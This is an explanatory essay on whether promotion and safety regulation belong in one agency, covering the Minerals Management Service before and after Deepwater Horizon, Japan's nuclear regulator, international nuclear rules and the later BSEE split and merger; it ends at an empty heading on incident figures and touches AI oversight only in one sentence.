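# Separating promotion from safety regulation after Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima, and the same question for AI

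## What it means to promote an industry and regulate its safety

Governments often want an industry to be both large and safe, and many have made one agency or ministry responsible for promoting the industry and regulating its safety. Two accidents less than a year apart made that arrangement publicly controversial. On April 20, 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killed 11 of its crew and released more than four million barrels of oil. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck northern Japan, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant melted down.

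Critics in both countries blamed the placement of promotion and safety regulation in the same organization. The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) sold offshore leases, collected the revenue from them and regulated the safety of the drilling. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Reorganization followed quickly, as Christopher Carrigan describes in *Structured to Fail?*, a study of regulators with several missions. The US Interior Department announced the breakup of MMS about a month after the spill began, and the Japanese government announced a plan to take nuclear safety out of METI five months after the tsunami. Congress had applied the same remedy in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, into two bodies. Carrigan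 infers from such reforms that policymakers evidently believed structure was to blame, or at least saw reorganization as a workable answer to public anger, but the reforms don't show whether the structure caused the failures.

In July 2026 the Interior Department merged offshore leasing and offshore safety back into one agency. Several governments have placed the bodies that test or supervise AI inside departments that also work to expand the industry.

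### Dual mandates and regulatory capture

Promotion means government work to make an industry grow, through leasing, subsidies, export support, investment targets or advocacy. Safety regulation means setting safety rules, checking compliance and being able to order a change or a halt. The power to halt matters a good deal here because a halt directly reduces the production that promoters want. A dual mandate is the duty of one body, or one minister, to do both. The definition includes ministers to cover cases like NISA's, where the safety agency had no growth target but the minister above it did.

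Regulatory capture is a different fault, in which a regulator serves the interests of the industry it regulates instead of the public's. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss argue that observers diagnose capture far too readily. They count regulation as captured only if it is bent away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself," in a definition quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*

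A dual mandate needs no such action, because a legislature can write it into law. The statute that governed MMS called for both the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources and the protection of health, safety and the environment. An official who put leasing first under that law may have been doing what Congress asked. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests that one way to define "the public interest" is to read it from the statutes Congress has passed. By that definition, favoring growth is hard to call capture when the statute calls for growth, even though it may be bad for safety.

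Capture can also threaten a regulator that has nothing to promote. The classic alleged case is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him to leave the commission alone, because it would become more inclined as it aged "to take the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

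They place MMS among the recent cases in which capture is plausible but has little proof. The agency's best-known scandals involved gifts from oil companies and sexual relationships with their employees. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan argued that this misconduct occurred largely in the revenue unit, which was separate from the regulatory offices in location and function. If he is right, the scandals are weak evidence of capture among the people who approved wells.

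Moving promotion to another agency ends a regulator's dual mandate, but it doesn't stop companies from lobbying the regulator, hiring its staff or knowing far more about the technology than its inspectors do.

### How a dual mandate could weaken safety

Promotion can interfere with safety regulation most directly through the chain of command. Suppose an inspector wants to close a plant for six months. The recommendation goes to a superior who is also responsible for the country's power supply. That person can reject it, delay it or send it back for more study, all without issuing an improper order. Staff learn which recommendations meet this resistance and stop making some of them.

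Money and career incentives can both lead officials to favor promoting an industry over regulating its safety. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed in May 2010, concluded in its full report that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). It said that politicians wanted lease revenue and companies wanted faster permits, and that these pressures together often led MMS to favor development over safety. Individual officials can face a similar incentive. In a ministry where most of the senior posts involve promoting the industry, a young official gains little from a reputation for holding up projects.

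That problem also arises when staff move between the two functions. An engineer on a two-year loan to the safety agency will soon be working again for the people whose plants she is now inspecting. To address this, Japan's reformers drafted a "no return rule" for the regulator that was to replace NISA. According to an April 2012 article in Nuclear Engineering International by Masahito Kinoshita of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, the draft rule barred seven top officials from returning to their old ministries and applied to 12 middle managers in principle, with exceptions. Most of the planned staff of up to 495 would have remained free to return. But a regulator that takes no staff from the promoting ministry also loses access to many of the people who know the industry.

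Even staff who face no pressure may not know what to put first, a problem that scholars of public administration call goal ambiguity. Carrigan reports that it helps explain why regulators with several missions do worse, since employees struggle to connect their own work with the agency's goals. The National Commission found the same problem at MMS, which had neither a clearly stated mission nor adequate guidance on balancing its duties. Staff in that position tend to look at what their superiors count, and leases sold or plants opened each year are easier to count than accidents prevented.

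### Why neglect is hard to see

Some invented numbers show how large this difference in visibility can be. Suppose careful regulation holds an industry's chance of a disaster to 1 in 500 each year, and neglect raises it fivefold, to 1 in 100. If each year's chance is independent of the last, the probability of going *n* years without a disaster is 0.998ⁿ under careful regulation and 0.99ⁿ under neglect.

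| Years | No disaster, careful regulation | No disaster, neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 96% |
| 20 | 96% | 82% |
| 50 | 90% | 61% |

A minister who neglects safety for a four-year term will almost certainly see no disaster in that time. Even twenty years of neglect would pass without one about 82% of the time, compared with 96% under a careful regulator, so an outsider can learn little from the absence of a disaster. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the regulator was neglectful should still put it at about 46% after twenty years without a disaster (0.82 / (0.82 + 0.96)).

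If a disaster costs $40 billion, an extra risk of 0.008 a year adds an expected annual loss of $320 million. Annual accounts include lease income but not this expected loss. Congress seems to have had a similar imbalance in its oversight of MMS. According to Carrigan's account, as reported by The Regulatory Review, Congress concentrated on the agency's revenue collection in the years before the spill and gave its regulatory work little critical attention.

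Better data can narrow the gap, because gas releases and near misses are far more common than disasters and a regulator can count them. The National Commission found that US law had not required offshore operators to report either, and it recommended that the government start collecting data on both.

Separation only partly helps with this problem. The director of a stand-alone safety agency no longer has a more visible goal competing for their attention, but the agency faces the same difficulty when it asks for money. After twenty quiet years, budget officials may well wonder why it needs so many inspectors, and the agency will have no averted disaster to point to.

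### The case for keeping the functions together

The argument for combining promotion and regulation is that work on one can help with the other. Economists have long held that when two tasks are related in this way, the same person or organization should do both. Carrigan adds that writers on goal ambiguity tend to miss this because they treat goals and tasks as the same thing. Two goals can conflict even when the tasks that serve them draw on the same knowledge. In offshore leasing, for example, the geological data that help an agency price a block of seabed are also relevant to how dangerous a well there might be.

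His opening example is the US Federal Reserve, which sets monetary policy and also supervises banks. In March 2010 a House committee considered whether it should keep doing both. Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, who both chaired the Federal Reserve during their careers, stressed that its expertise made it unusually well placed to oversee large banks. Supporters also argued that supervision supplied useful data for monetary policy and helped the Federal Reserve lend more wisely in a crisis. Opponents answered that it had officials on site at Lehman Brothers and still failed to stop the bank from disguising its debts. They also feared that a central bank might bend monetary policy to protect struggling banks it supervised. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve and created a vice chair position to give supervision more weight.

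Some decisions also involve both promotion and safety regulation. The National Commission wanted safety regulation to be independent, but it also recommended that companies demonstrate their competence before bidding for leases in high-risk areas, and that leases require the holder to be able to contain a spill. Leasing officials would have to write those terms, and safety engineers would have to judge them. If the two groups work for different agencies, someone has to arrange for them to share data and settle disagreements, and permits may take longer. The commission listed the difficulty of coordinating with many other agencies among MMS's existing problems.

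Carrigan's statistical comparison of US agencies found that regulators with other major missions generally perform worse, and he argues only that combining missions in one agency can still be preferable in some cases. The case for combining them is strongest when the knowledge they share is hard to pass between agencies, and much weaker when a data-sharing agreement would be enough.

### Degrees of separation

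"Separation" can mean at least three reforms, which differ mainly in who settles disputes between promotion and safety regulation. Separation between units gives each function its own division inside one agency, and the head of the agency still decides. MMS already had some of this, with separate divisions for revenue management and resource management. Separation between agencies gives each function its own director, but if both agencies belong to one department, its secretary can still trade one goal against the other. The American split of 2010–2011 was of this kind. Under separation between ministries, disputes go to the cabinet or the head of government, and at least two ministers have to argue them in front of colleagues. Japan chose this when it moved nuclear safety regulation out of METI and attached it to the environment ministry.

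A regulator's distance from the promoting agency on an organization chart is a poor guide to its independence. A regulator is independent if no promoting minister can direct its decisions and it has its own legal powers, budget and protected leadership. Congress placed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inside the Federal Reserve but, as Carrigan explains, gave the Federal Reserve's board no power to review the bureau's rules, enforcement actions or budget. A regulator in a separate ministry may have a minister who is as eager as the promoters to see plants running.

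### The international nuclear rule

Governments have gone further toward an international rule separating promotion from safety regulation in nuclear power than in any other industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, convened the 1994 conference that adopted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Article 8 requires each state party to have a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Its second paragraph requires "an effective separation" between that body's functions and those of any organization "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy." The word "utilization" extends the rule beyond ministries that promote nuclear energy to organizations that use it, such as a state-owned power company.

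The convention requires states to separate the functions of promotion and regulation, but it does not prescribe how. It does not call for a separate ministry, an independent commission, or a regulator with its own budget and leaders on fixed terms. A state can therefore argue that a safety agency inside a promoting ministry complies, as long as the promoters do not steer the agency's decisions. The convention is more specific about powers. Article 7 requires a state's legal framework to prohibit operating a plant without a license and to provide for inspecting plants and suspending or revoking licenses.

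The treaty's enforcement is light by design, with no inspectors or penalties. Its preamble calls it an "incentive Convention" and commits states to principles rather than detailed standards. Each government reports on its own compliance, and the others review the reports at meetings held at most three years apart. The debates at these meetings are confidential, but the states publish an agreed summary. If two governments disagree about what the convention means, they consult each other.

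The IAEA's safety standard on governmental and regulatory frameworks, GSR Part 1, also requires governments to make the regulator effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from bodies that could unduly influence them (Requirement 4). This goes further than Article 8 by explicitly requiring independent decisions, but it too leaves the choice of structure to governments, and IAEA standards do not bind states in running their own plants. *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003), a report by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, recommends that states write the basic principles into law and support them with systematic quality management of the regulator's work.

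Whether a regulator is "effectively" independent is harder to judge than its place on an organization chart. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an IAEA review team in 2007 considered NISA effectively independent of METI, though it was still part of the ministry, and suggested that Japanese law could make this independence clearer.

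## The Minerals Management Service before the Deepwater Horizon blowout

### Royalties, leases and safety in one agency

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) by secretarial order in January 1982, in response to a scandal over unpaid royalties. Until then, the US Geological Survey, a scientific bureau of the Interior Department, had collected what companies owed for oil and gas from federal lands and waters. The Linowes Commission found that the Survey could not manage this effectively, according to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, delivered to lawmakers for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The commission thought oil companies were practically on an honor system, reporting their own output and paying what they said they owed.

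Watt then gave the new agency the rest of the government's offshore oil work. Before 1982 the Bureau of Land Management sold offshore leases and the Geological Survey regulated the drilling, so separate agencies within one department handled promotion and safety regulation. MMS took over both jobs. Watt wanted far more drilling, and *Case Study* (Mulligan 2011), a teaching case on MMS, describes his push for production. His five-year leasing program covered nearly a billion acres of seabed, and from 1983 MMS offered whole regions for lease at once instead of selected tracts.

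The agency now had three functions (leasing, revenue and safety) but only two main arms. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, one arm oversaw offshore oil and gas activities and the other collected the revenue, so leasing and safety regulation shared an arm. In the Gulf of Mexico, the supervisors for leasing and for field operations reported to the same regional director. Above the regional director were an associate director for offshore energy, the director of MMS, an assistant secretary for land and minerals, and the secretary. The regional director could settle a dispute between leasing and safety staff, but a dispute between revenue and safety staff had to go up to the director of MMS.

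MMS collected an average of about $13 billion a year from offshore and onshore minerals, and more than $23 billion in fiscal 2008, when oil prices hit a record. It was one of the federal government's biggest sources of non-tax revenue.

### Safety oversight falls behind deepwater drilling

In 1985 the Gulf had 65 producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet. By 2009 it had 602, and deepwater oil production had grown by 2,000 percent. At the time of the blowout, MMS had 60 inspectors in the region, nearly the same number as in 1985. They were responsible for almost 4,000 facilities, many of them a long helicopter flight from shore.

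According to the National Commission's *Final Report* (2011), resources for MMS's offshore programs reached their lowest point in 1996, just as deepwater development was expanding. The year before, Congress had excused companies from some royalties on deepwater oil, encouraging the riskiest drilling while the agency that regulated it had less to spend.

Office staff also had more drilling permit applications to review. Applications in the Gulf rose 71 percent, from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, according to *A New Horizon*, a review of MMS by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General that the secretary requested in May 2010. Almost half of the inspectors who answered the Inspector General's survey said they had not received enough training.

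MMS had difficulty hiring better-qualified people because the industry paid more. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) describes Interior employees saying this in interviews with the National Commission's staff. One federal employee said BP and the industry had ten times the expertise MMS could bring to containing a deepwater well. He was describing the effort to stop the spill, when MMS had four or five people in Houston overseeing BP, but the same lack of expertise would have affected the review of a complicated well design.

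#### The rule on safety management

MMS inspectors worked mainly from a checklist of equipment. They could confirm that a valve was present and had passed its test, but the checklist did not cover whether a company had thought through the dangers of a particular well. Britain and Norway had moved toward requiring each operator to identify the hazards of its own operation, decide how to control them and satisfy the regulator that the controls work.

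In 1991, MMS proposed requiring offshore operators to have safety management systems. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, published a voluntary standard in 1993, and MMS encouraged companies to adopt it instead of making it compulsory. The agency asked for comments on a mandatory rule in 2006 and proposed one in June 2009. The proposal covered only four elements of a full system, including hazard analysis and the management of changes to a plan. Companies, including BP, objected that the voluntary approach was working, and MMS still had no mandatory rule in force on the day of the blowout.

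The National Commission blamed both industry and skeptical political appointees for the delay. The first version of the rule came out in October 2010, according to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which later took over offshore safety. The rule had been stuck for nearly twenty years but took six months once it had political support, which suggests the technical work was not the main obstacle.

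It is less certain that a better system would have saved lives. Weaver, writing in the Houston Journal of International Law, cites the commission's finding that deaths per hour worked were more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters from 2004 to 2009. The commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. But most of these deaths came from ordinary accidents such as falls, crane failures and helicopter crashes, and a rig with few such accidents can still have a blowout. The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without a lost-time injury, and BP executives were on board on April 20 partly to congratulate the crew.

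#### Incident reports

In 2003 MMS also tried to require operators to report all unintended gas releases, since even a small leak can lead to an explosion. The Offshore Operators Committee, an industry group, called the requirement too burdensome, and the White House strongly opposed it, according to the National Commission. The final rule of 2006 required a report only if a release led to the shutdown of equipment or a process. As a result, the government had no record of most smaller leaks, which could have shown which platforms were getting worse.

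This episode fits poorly with the theory that MMS simply preferred production. MMS had the dual mandate, yet it asked for stricter rules, and officials above it sided with the industry.

#### Blowout preventers

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of a well. As a last resort, its blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades, cuts through the drill pipe and closes off the well. The cut is harder in deep water because the pipe is often stronger and the surrounding water pressure works against the blades. MMS paid for studies of the device, and in 2004 a consultant reported that it might not work in deep water. MMS required no changes afterward, according to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010).

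Since 2003, MMS had required companies applying for a permit to show that their shear rams could cut the pipe they planned to use. After the blowout, the MMS engineer who reviewed the Macondo application testified that he had not asked BP for this proof. The problem was partly enforcement, so a stricter rule might have gone unenforced too. In 1998, MMS had also let companies test blowout preventers every two weeks instead of every week, after the industry argued that the extra tests cost money without making wells safer.

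A statement at a 2010 U.S. House hearing described oil companies as "essentially on the honor system" in safety matters. The Linowes panel had made the same complaint about royalties in 1982.

### The government's decisions on the Macondo well

BP leased the block of seabed where it later drilled the Macondo well in March 2008, for about $34 million. Four parts of the government's oversight of the well have drawn the most criticism. The agency's role in promoting offshore production may have influenced all four, but an instruction, a legal deadline or a bonus that favored production would be stronger evidence of that than the fact that a decision helped BP.

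In April 2009 MMS approved BP's exploration plan without a separate environmental assessment, using a "categorical exclusion," an exemption that US environmental law allows for types of activity that normally do little harm. The Interior Department had applied it to most exploration in the central and western Gulf since the 1980s, so BP's exemption was routine. MMS had studied drilling in those parts of the Gulf three times in 2007, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that the science MMS accepted failed to predict how large a blowout could be. About ten years before the disaster, MMS had warned about blowouts on the deep seabed in its assessment of a Shell project.

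The pressure on MMS to move quickly is well documented. Federal law gave the agency 30 days to act on an exploration plan, and the administration asked Congress to remove that deadline after the blowout, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Names Senior Interior Officials to Lead Minerals Management Service Restructuring*. Thirty days leaves little time for a serious assessment, but Congress set the deadline, and it would have applied to any agency reviewing the plans. There is no record that the officials who approved Macondo skipped the assessment to bring in revenue.

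BP had one spill response plan for the whole Gulf, which MMS approved in July 2009. The plan listed walruses and sea otters among the region's wildlife and named as a contact a scientist who had died in 2005. In it, BP claimed it could recover almost 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The Macondo well leaked around 60,000 barrels a day, and skimming vessels recovered about 3 percent of the oil. Other large companies had submitted nearly identical plans that also listed walruses, and MMS had accepted those too.

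A motive to promote production is only an inference here. Because the plan mentions walruses, it looks more as if nobody read it closely, and sending it back would have reduced production little, if at all. Still, an agency that valued safety more highly might have given someone the time to read it.

In the last week before the blowout, BP changed its design for the final section of the well and its procedure for closing the well until production could begin. MMS approved the changes quickly, sometimes on the day BP asked. On April 16 it approved a procedure that placed a cement plug about 3,300 feet below the seabed, though its rules normally required a plug within 1,000 feet. To test the seal with the plug that deep, the crew had to replace a long column of heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, which left less weight holding back the oil and gas. Time's *Washington's Revolving Door*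 reports that MMS officials scaled back tests on the blowout preventer in the days before the explosion.

The Deepwater Horizon cost BP about $1 million a day to operate, so the company had reason to want quick answers from MMS. MMS engineers knew what a delay cost, and there were too few of them to keep up easily with the growing number of applications. Those pressures are documented, but there is no documented evidence that MMS approved these particular changes in order to raise output or revenue.

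Before leaving a well, a crew can run a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to check the cement at the bottom. If oil or gas flows in, or the pressure climbs again, the cement has not sealed. MMS did not require this test and had no standard for interpreting the result. An interim rule issued after the accident first required it, and in 2012 BSEE narrowed the requirement to wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed and certain others.

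The gap fits MMS's wider habit of leaving technical matters to the industry. Eilperin and Higham (2010) reported in the Washington Post article *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure* that two weeks after the blowout, MMS completed a regulation on dangerous undersea pressures by adopting an industry text, as it had done dozens of times before. *Regulatory failures*, a summary of the National Commission's findings on the industry site Oil & Gas IQ, also notes that the government left critical drilling steps to the companies. MMS may have done so because it wanted production, lacked engineers or believed the companies knew best, and the absence of a rule doesn't show which.

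### The National Commission's findings

The National Commission traced the immediate causes of the blowout to mistakes by BP, which operated the well; Halliburton, which cemented it; and Transocean, which owned the rig. It concluded that the loss of the well "could have been prevented."

The blowout followed a series of errors that compounded one another. Halliburton sealed the bottom of the well with cement foamed with nitrogen, though the commission found that several of Halliburton's own laboratory tests had indicated the foam might be unstable. BP decided against a further test of the cement and sent home the contractors who would have run it. The negative-pressure test then showed 1,400 pounds per square inch on the drill pipe, a sign that the well was not sealed, but BP and Transocean staff explained the reading away and treated the test as a success. The crew went on replacing mud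 with seawater and missed signs that gas was entering the well. When the well blew out, the blowout preventer failed to seal it.

Many of these choices saved time. The commission found that management had no reliable way to check the risk before approving a faster option, but it did not claim that the men on the rig had knowingly traded safety for money. Halliburton disputed the commission's account of the February and April foam tests and said the commission had "selectively omitted information," according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Panel*.

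William Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, asked whether BP was one bad company or part of a complacent industry. Because Halliburton and Transocean worked in nearly every ocean, he "reluctantly" concluded that the problem was system-wide, according to the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011). His co-chair, Bob Graham, said that regulators had lacked both the capacity and the will to demand high safety standards.

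Graham was harsher about the dual mandate. He said the conflict inside MMS had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety as a priority in the department," in remarks carried by ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The agency's former directors also told the National Commission that revenue came first, and that royalty questions took up much of their time at the expense of overseeing drilling. Their account is some of the best evidence against the structure of MMS because they ran the agency and had little to gain by saying this. But they mainly described a shortage of attention, which doesn't show that a director ever ordered an engineer to approve a dangerous well to raise revenue.

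The commission reported more direct evidence from leasing, where some managers had changed or played down their scientists' findings on environmental harm to get plans approved faster. Some employees' performance plans and cash awards depended on meeting deadlines for leasing or development approvals. The Denver Post's history of the agency includes a similar complaint, that MMS suppressed its scientists' warnings that drilling in the Arctic could harm fish, polar bears and whales. These incidents show that promotion affected the daily work of people who were supposed to assess risk, although they concern environmental review more than well engineering.

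### Carrigan's case for outside pressure

Carrigan devotes two chapters of his study to MMS and accepts much of this record, but he disputes that the agency's 1982 design led to the disaster. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's summary of his later book, he examined the influence of revenue collection and energy development on safety regulation and found several flaws in the usual theory.

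His argument about revenue starts with where the staff worked. Most of the revenue staff were near Denver, Colorado, while the offshore regulators were in Louisiana, near the Gulf. The two groups had different bosses, different skills and little reason to meet. An engineer in New Orleans reviewing a well did not work alongside anyone who would have to report lower royalties if the well was late.

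The agency's ethics scandals only partly fit the pattern of promotion conflicting with safety regulation. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general, Earl Devaney, reported on the Colorado office that collected royalties in the form of oil and gas and sold them. Nearly a third of its staff had accepted gifts from energy companies, and Devaney described a "culture of substance abuse and promiscuity." A second report, in May 2010, found that some safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from companies they inspected. One inspector had reported no violations on a company's platforms while he was negotiating for a job there.

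The Lake Charles office did not oversee Macondo, so neither report explains the decisions on that well. But the second is evidence that corruption at MMS was not confined to the revenue arm. The manager of the Lake Charles district told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry," and explained that inspectors and platform workers had grown up in the same towns. According to the Ecological Society of America, Elizabeth Birnbaum, who directed MMS until May 2010, also suggested that the trouble might be rooted in regulators living in the same communities as the people they regulated, and she proposed rotating inspectors regularly. Moving leasing to another agency would not have removed these local ties.

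Carrigan attributes the agency's tilt toward production mainly to Congress, the White House and public opinion. Much in the record supports this view. President Clinton signed the deepwater royalty law of 1995, and Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes how the Clinton administration's drive to "reinvent" government also changed MMS. In 2001 President Bush ordered agencies to speed up energy permits. Congress opened more of the Gulf in 2006 and let its long-standing ban on drilling off other coasts lapse in 2008, during a campaign in which crowds chanted "drill, baby, drill." Three weeks before the blowout, President Obama announced plans to open new areas off the Atlantic coast and in the eastern Gulf.

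Public opinion was moving the same way. Carrigan cites a long-running Gallup question on whether environmental protection or economic growth should come first. In March 2010, 53 percent chose growth and 38 percent the environment. US waters had gone almost forty years without a large spill from a blowout, so politicians had little reason to think they were sacrificing safety for oil. Watchdogs, too, were mostly concerned with issues other than safety. Brian said her group had published five reports on MMS since 1995, focused primarily on lost royalties.

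*Regulatory Blowout* (2010), by the Center for Progressive Reform, also blames both MMS and the wider regulatory system. This is a useful check because the Center, a group of scholars who favor stronger regulation, has little political reason to excuse the agency.

Carrigan's argument in *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book on regulatory capture, is strongest on the conflict between revenue and safety. Distance and separate management kept the revenue staff away from drilling decisions. But the two sides shared a director, and former directors' testimony suggests that safety lost out in the competition for the director's time.

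Carrigan's argument is weaker on leasing. Leasing and safety staff worked in the same region, often in the same office, under the same regional director, and some staff could earn awards for approving plans on time. Carrigan can reply that the demand for more leasing came from elected politicians, which is probably true, but the structure of MMS affected how the agency responded. The officials who received that demand also supervised the people who could slow drilling down, so they could meet it without overruling anyone outside their agency.

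Two comparisons suggest that a separate safety agency would have struggled too. In 1969 a blowout off Santa Barbara, California, spilled tens of thousands of barrels of oil. Different agencies handled leasing and safety regulation at the time, yet the safety regulator, the Geological Survey, had let the operator use less protective steel casing than the rules normally required. The US Coast Guard is a closer comparison for 2010. It shared responsibility for offshore rig safety with MMS, but it sold no leases and collected no royalties. Its main rules for the rigs dated from 1982, and it still had not finished an update proposed in 1999 when the Deepwater Horizon sank in 2010.

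## The split of the offshore regulator in 2010–2011 and its merger in 2026

### Three bodies in place of one

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS on May 19, 2010, while oil was still flowing from the Macondo well. In the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010), he called energy development, enforcement and revenue collection "distinct and conflicting" missions. Secretary's Order 3299 assigned each to a separate body.

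Carrying out the order took more than sixteen months. In June 2010 Salazar issued Order 3302, which renamed MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE). The revenue staff left on October 1, 2010, to form the Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR). BOEMRE handled both leasing and safety for another year. On October 1, 2011, the department replaced it with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) and a separate safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

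BOEM took over leasing, the evaluation of oil and gas resources, environmental analysis and the review of companies' exploration plans, according to the Interior Department (2011). BSEE took over safety rules, drilling permits, inspections and the review of spill response plans, and it could suspend operations. To drill a well like Macondo, a company now needed BOEM to approve its exploration plan and BSEE to approve its drilling permit. In testimony to Congress, Michael Bromwich, who ran BOEMRE, counted plan approval as part of "the promotion of offshore energy development" (Interior Department, *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies*, 2011). The bureau that promoted drilling was therefore still the first to review a proposed well.

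All three agencies stayed in one department. ONRR moved to the assistant secretary for policy, management and budget, while BOEM and BSEE stayed under the assistant secretary for land and minerals management, who had supervised MMS. The widest separation, between revenue collection and the other two functions, probably mattered least, because revenue staff near Denver had already worked far from the engineers on the Gulf coast. Leasing and safety staff, who had shared a regional director, now had separate directors, but one assistant secretary could still settle any dispute between them.

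The split also had a weak legal basis. A 1950 reorganization plan gave the interior secretary the powers of most of the department's bureaus and allowed the secretary to reassign them (Hogue 2010, *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service*). Salazar broke up MMS under the same authority James Watt had used to create it. Salazar himself wanted a firmer legal basis. The day before he signed Order 3299, he told a Senate committee that an agency with such responsibilities "should not exist by fiat of a secretarial order."

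The House passed a bill in July 2010 that would have written three separate bodies into law, with heads confirmed by the Senate. Similar bills reached the Senate's calendar, but none became law. The House bill began in September 2009 as a plan by its sponsor, Nick Rahall, for a single office to lease federal land and waters for energy and collect the money. He thought dividing those jobs was inefficient, but after the blowout he and his colleagues rewrote the bill to divide them.

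### What the National Commission asked for

The National Commission published its report in January 2011, between Salazar's order and the final split. Its co-chairs, Graham and Reilly (2011), told a House committee that Congress should create an Offshore Safety Authority inside the Interior Department, with powers set out in its own statute. The commission wanted the head of the authority to have a technical background and a fixed term spanning presidencies. The authority would take over offshore safety duties from the Coast Guard and the pipeline regulators, and fees from oil companies would pay for it.

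Bromwich told Congress that this plan was in "general alignment" with BOEM and BSEE. He was right about the division of functions, since the commission also wanted separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. But the commission had also asked for protection from politics, which Salazar's order could not provide. In KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission*, Reilly called the Interior Department's changes "a move to the good" but "not enough." He thought a director with a set term was the only long-term way to keep revenue from again having too much influence on safety decisions.

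Congress never gave BSEE its own statute, and no law set a fixed term for its director or required the director to have a technical background. Responsibility for offshore safety also remained divided among agencies. Six people died in offshore incidents in 2019, and BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics* put only two of those deaths under BSEE's jurisdiction. Two deaths in a helicopter crash fell under the Federal Aviation Administration, and two in an accident with a survival capsule fell under the Coast Guard.

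The commission got little of what it wanted on funding. The Interior Department asked for another $55 million in inspection fees from the industry for 2012, but the House Appropriations Committee left the increase out of its bill. In 2026 BSEE's budget still depended on annual decisions by Congress. BSEE was a separate agency for almost fifteen years but never an independent regulator, because the secretary who promoted offshore drilling could direct its decisions and replace its director.

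### BSEE's slow start

GAO reviewed BSEE repeatedly, and its early reviews were critical. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) reported that the bureau still investigated accidents under policies written before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. These policies did not require investigators to plan their work or document evidence properly. BSEE also had no criteria for choosing between a warning, a fine and other penalties, so its inspectors treated similar violations differently. It had hired a consultant in 2012 to assess its oversight and again in 2013 to develop enforcement tools, but it acted on neither piece of work.

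BSEE had even reversed one of its own structural reforms. In 2011 it set up an environmental enforcement division whose field staff reported to a chief at headquarters instead of to the regional directors. This was meant to stop regional managers from underweighting environmental problems. In February 2015 BSEE put those staff back under the regional directors, and GAO found no analysis of the risks in BSEE's planning documents.

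A year later GAO criticized BSEE's leaders directly. Since 2012 the bureau had been developing a way to identify the riskiest production platforms for extra inspections. It halted a trial in 2016 because the risk model was of doubtful use and the instructions to inspectors were unclear. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017), headquarters had not made proper use of advice from regional staff who had worked on earlier risk-based inspections. BSEE had also tried three times to develop measures of its own performance but had not used any of them.

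The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government agencies, published a more favorable assessment the same month that concentrated on BSEE's successes, according to Bailey's *Differing views on BSEE performance* (2017). By 2021, GAO had closed all four of its 2017 recommendations as implemented. It also removed the restructuring of offshore oversight from its list of high-risk government programs, according to the Energy Workforce & Technology Council's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021). 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle* credits a program of more than 180 actions under Scott Angelle, BSEE's director in the first Trump administration.

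Other problems remained after that improvement. In April 2021, GAO criticized BSEE for relying on monthly surface observations to monitor about 8,600 miles of pipeline on the Gulf seabed, according to the Renewable Natural Resources Foundation's *GAO report finds that oversight of offshore oil and gas infrastructure*. By 2024, more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf, over 75 percent of the idle total, were overdue for plugging or removal, according to GAO figures in Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2024).

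Giving safety its own bureau did not quickly produce a good regulator. Most of the faults GAO found in 2016 and 2017 were internal, such as old procedures and distrust between headquarters and the field, and neither a split nor a merger would fix them. The backlog of old wells better supports the case for a merger. BSEE enforces the removal deadlines, while BOEM had spent more than a decade on proposals to deal with the financial risk, so a single director might have got both jobs finished sooner. However, GAO blamed slow work at both bureaus rather than the division between them.

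### What the incident figures show

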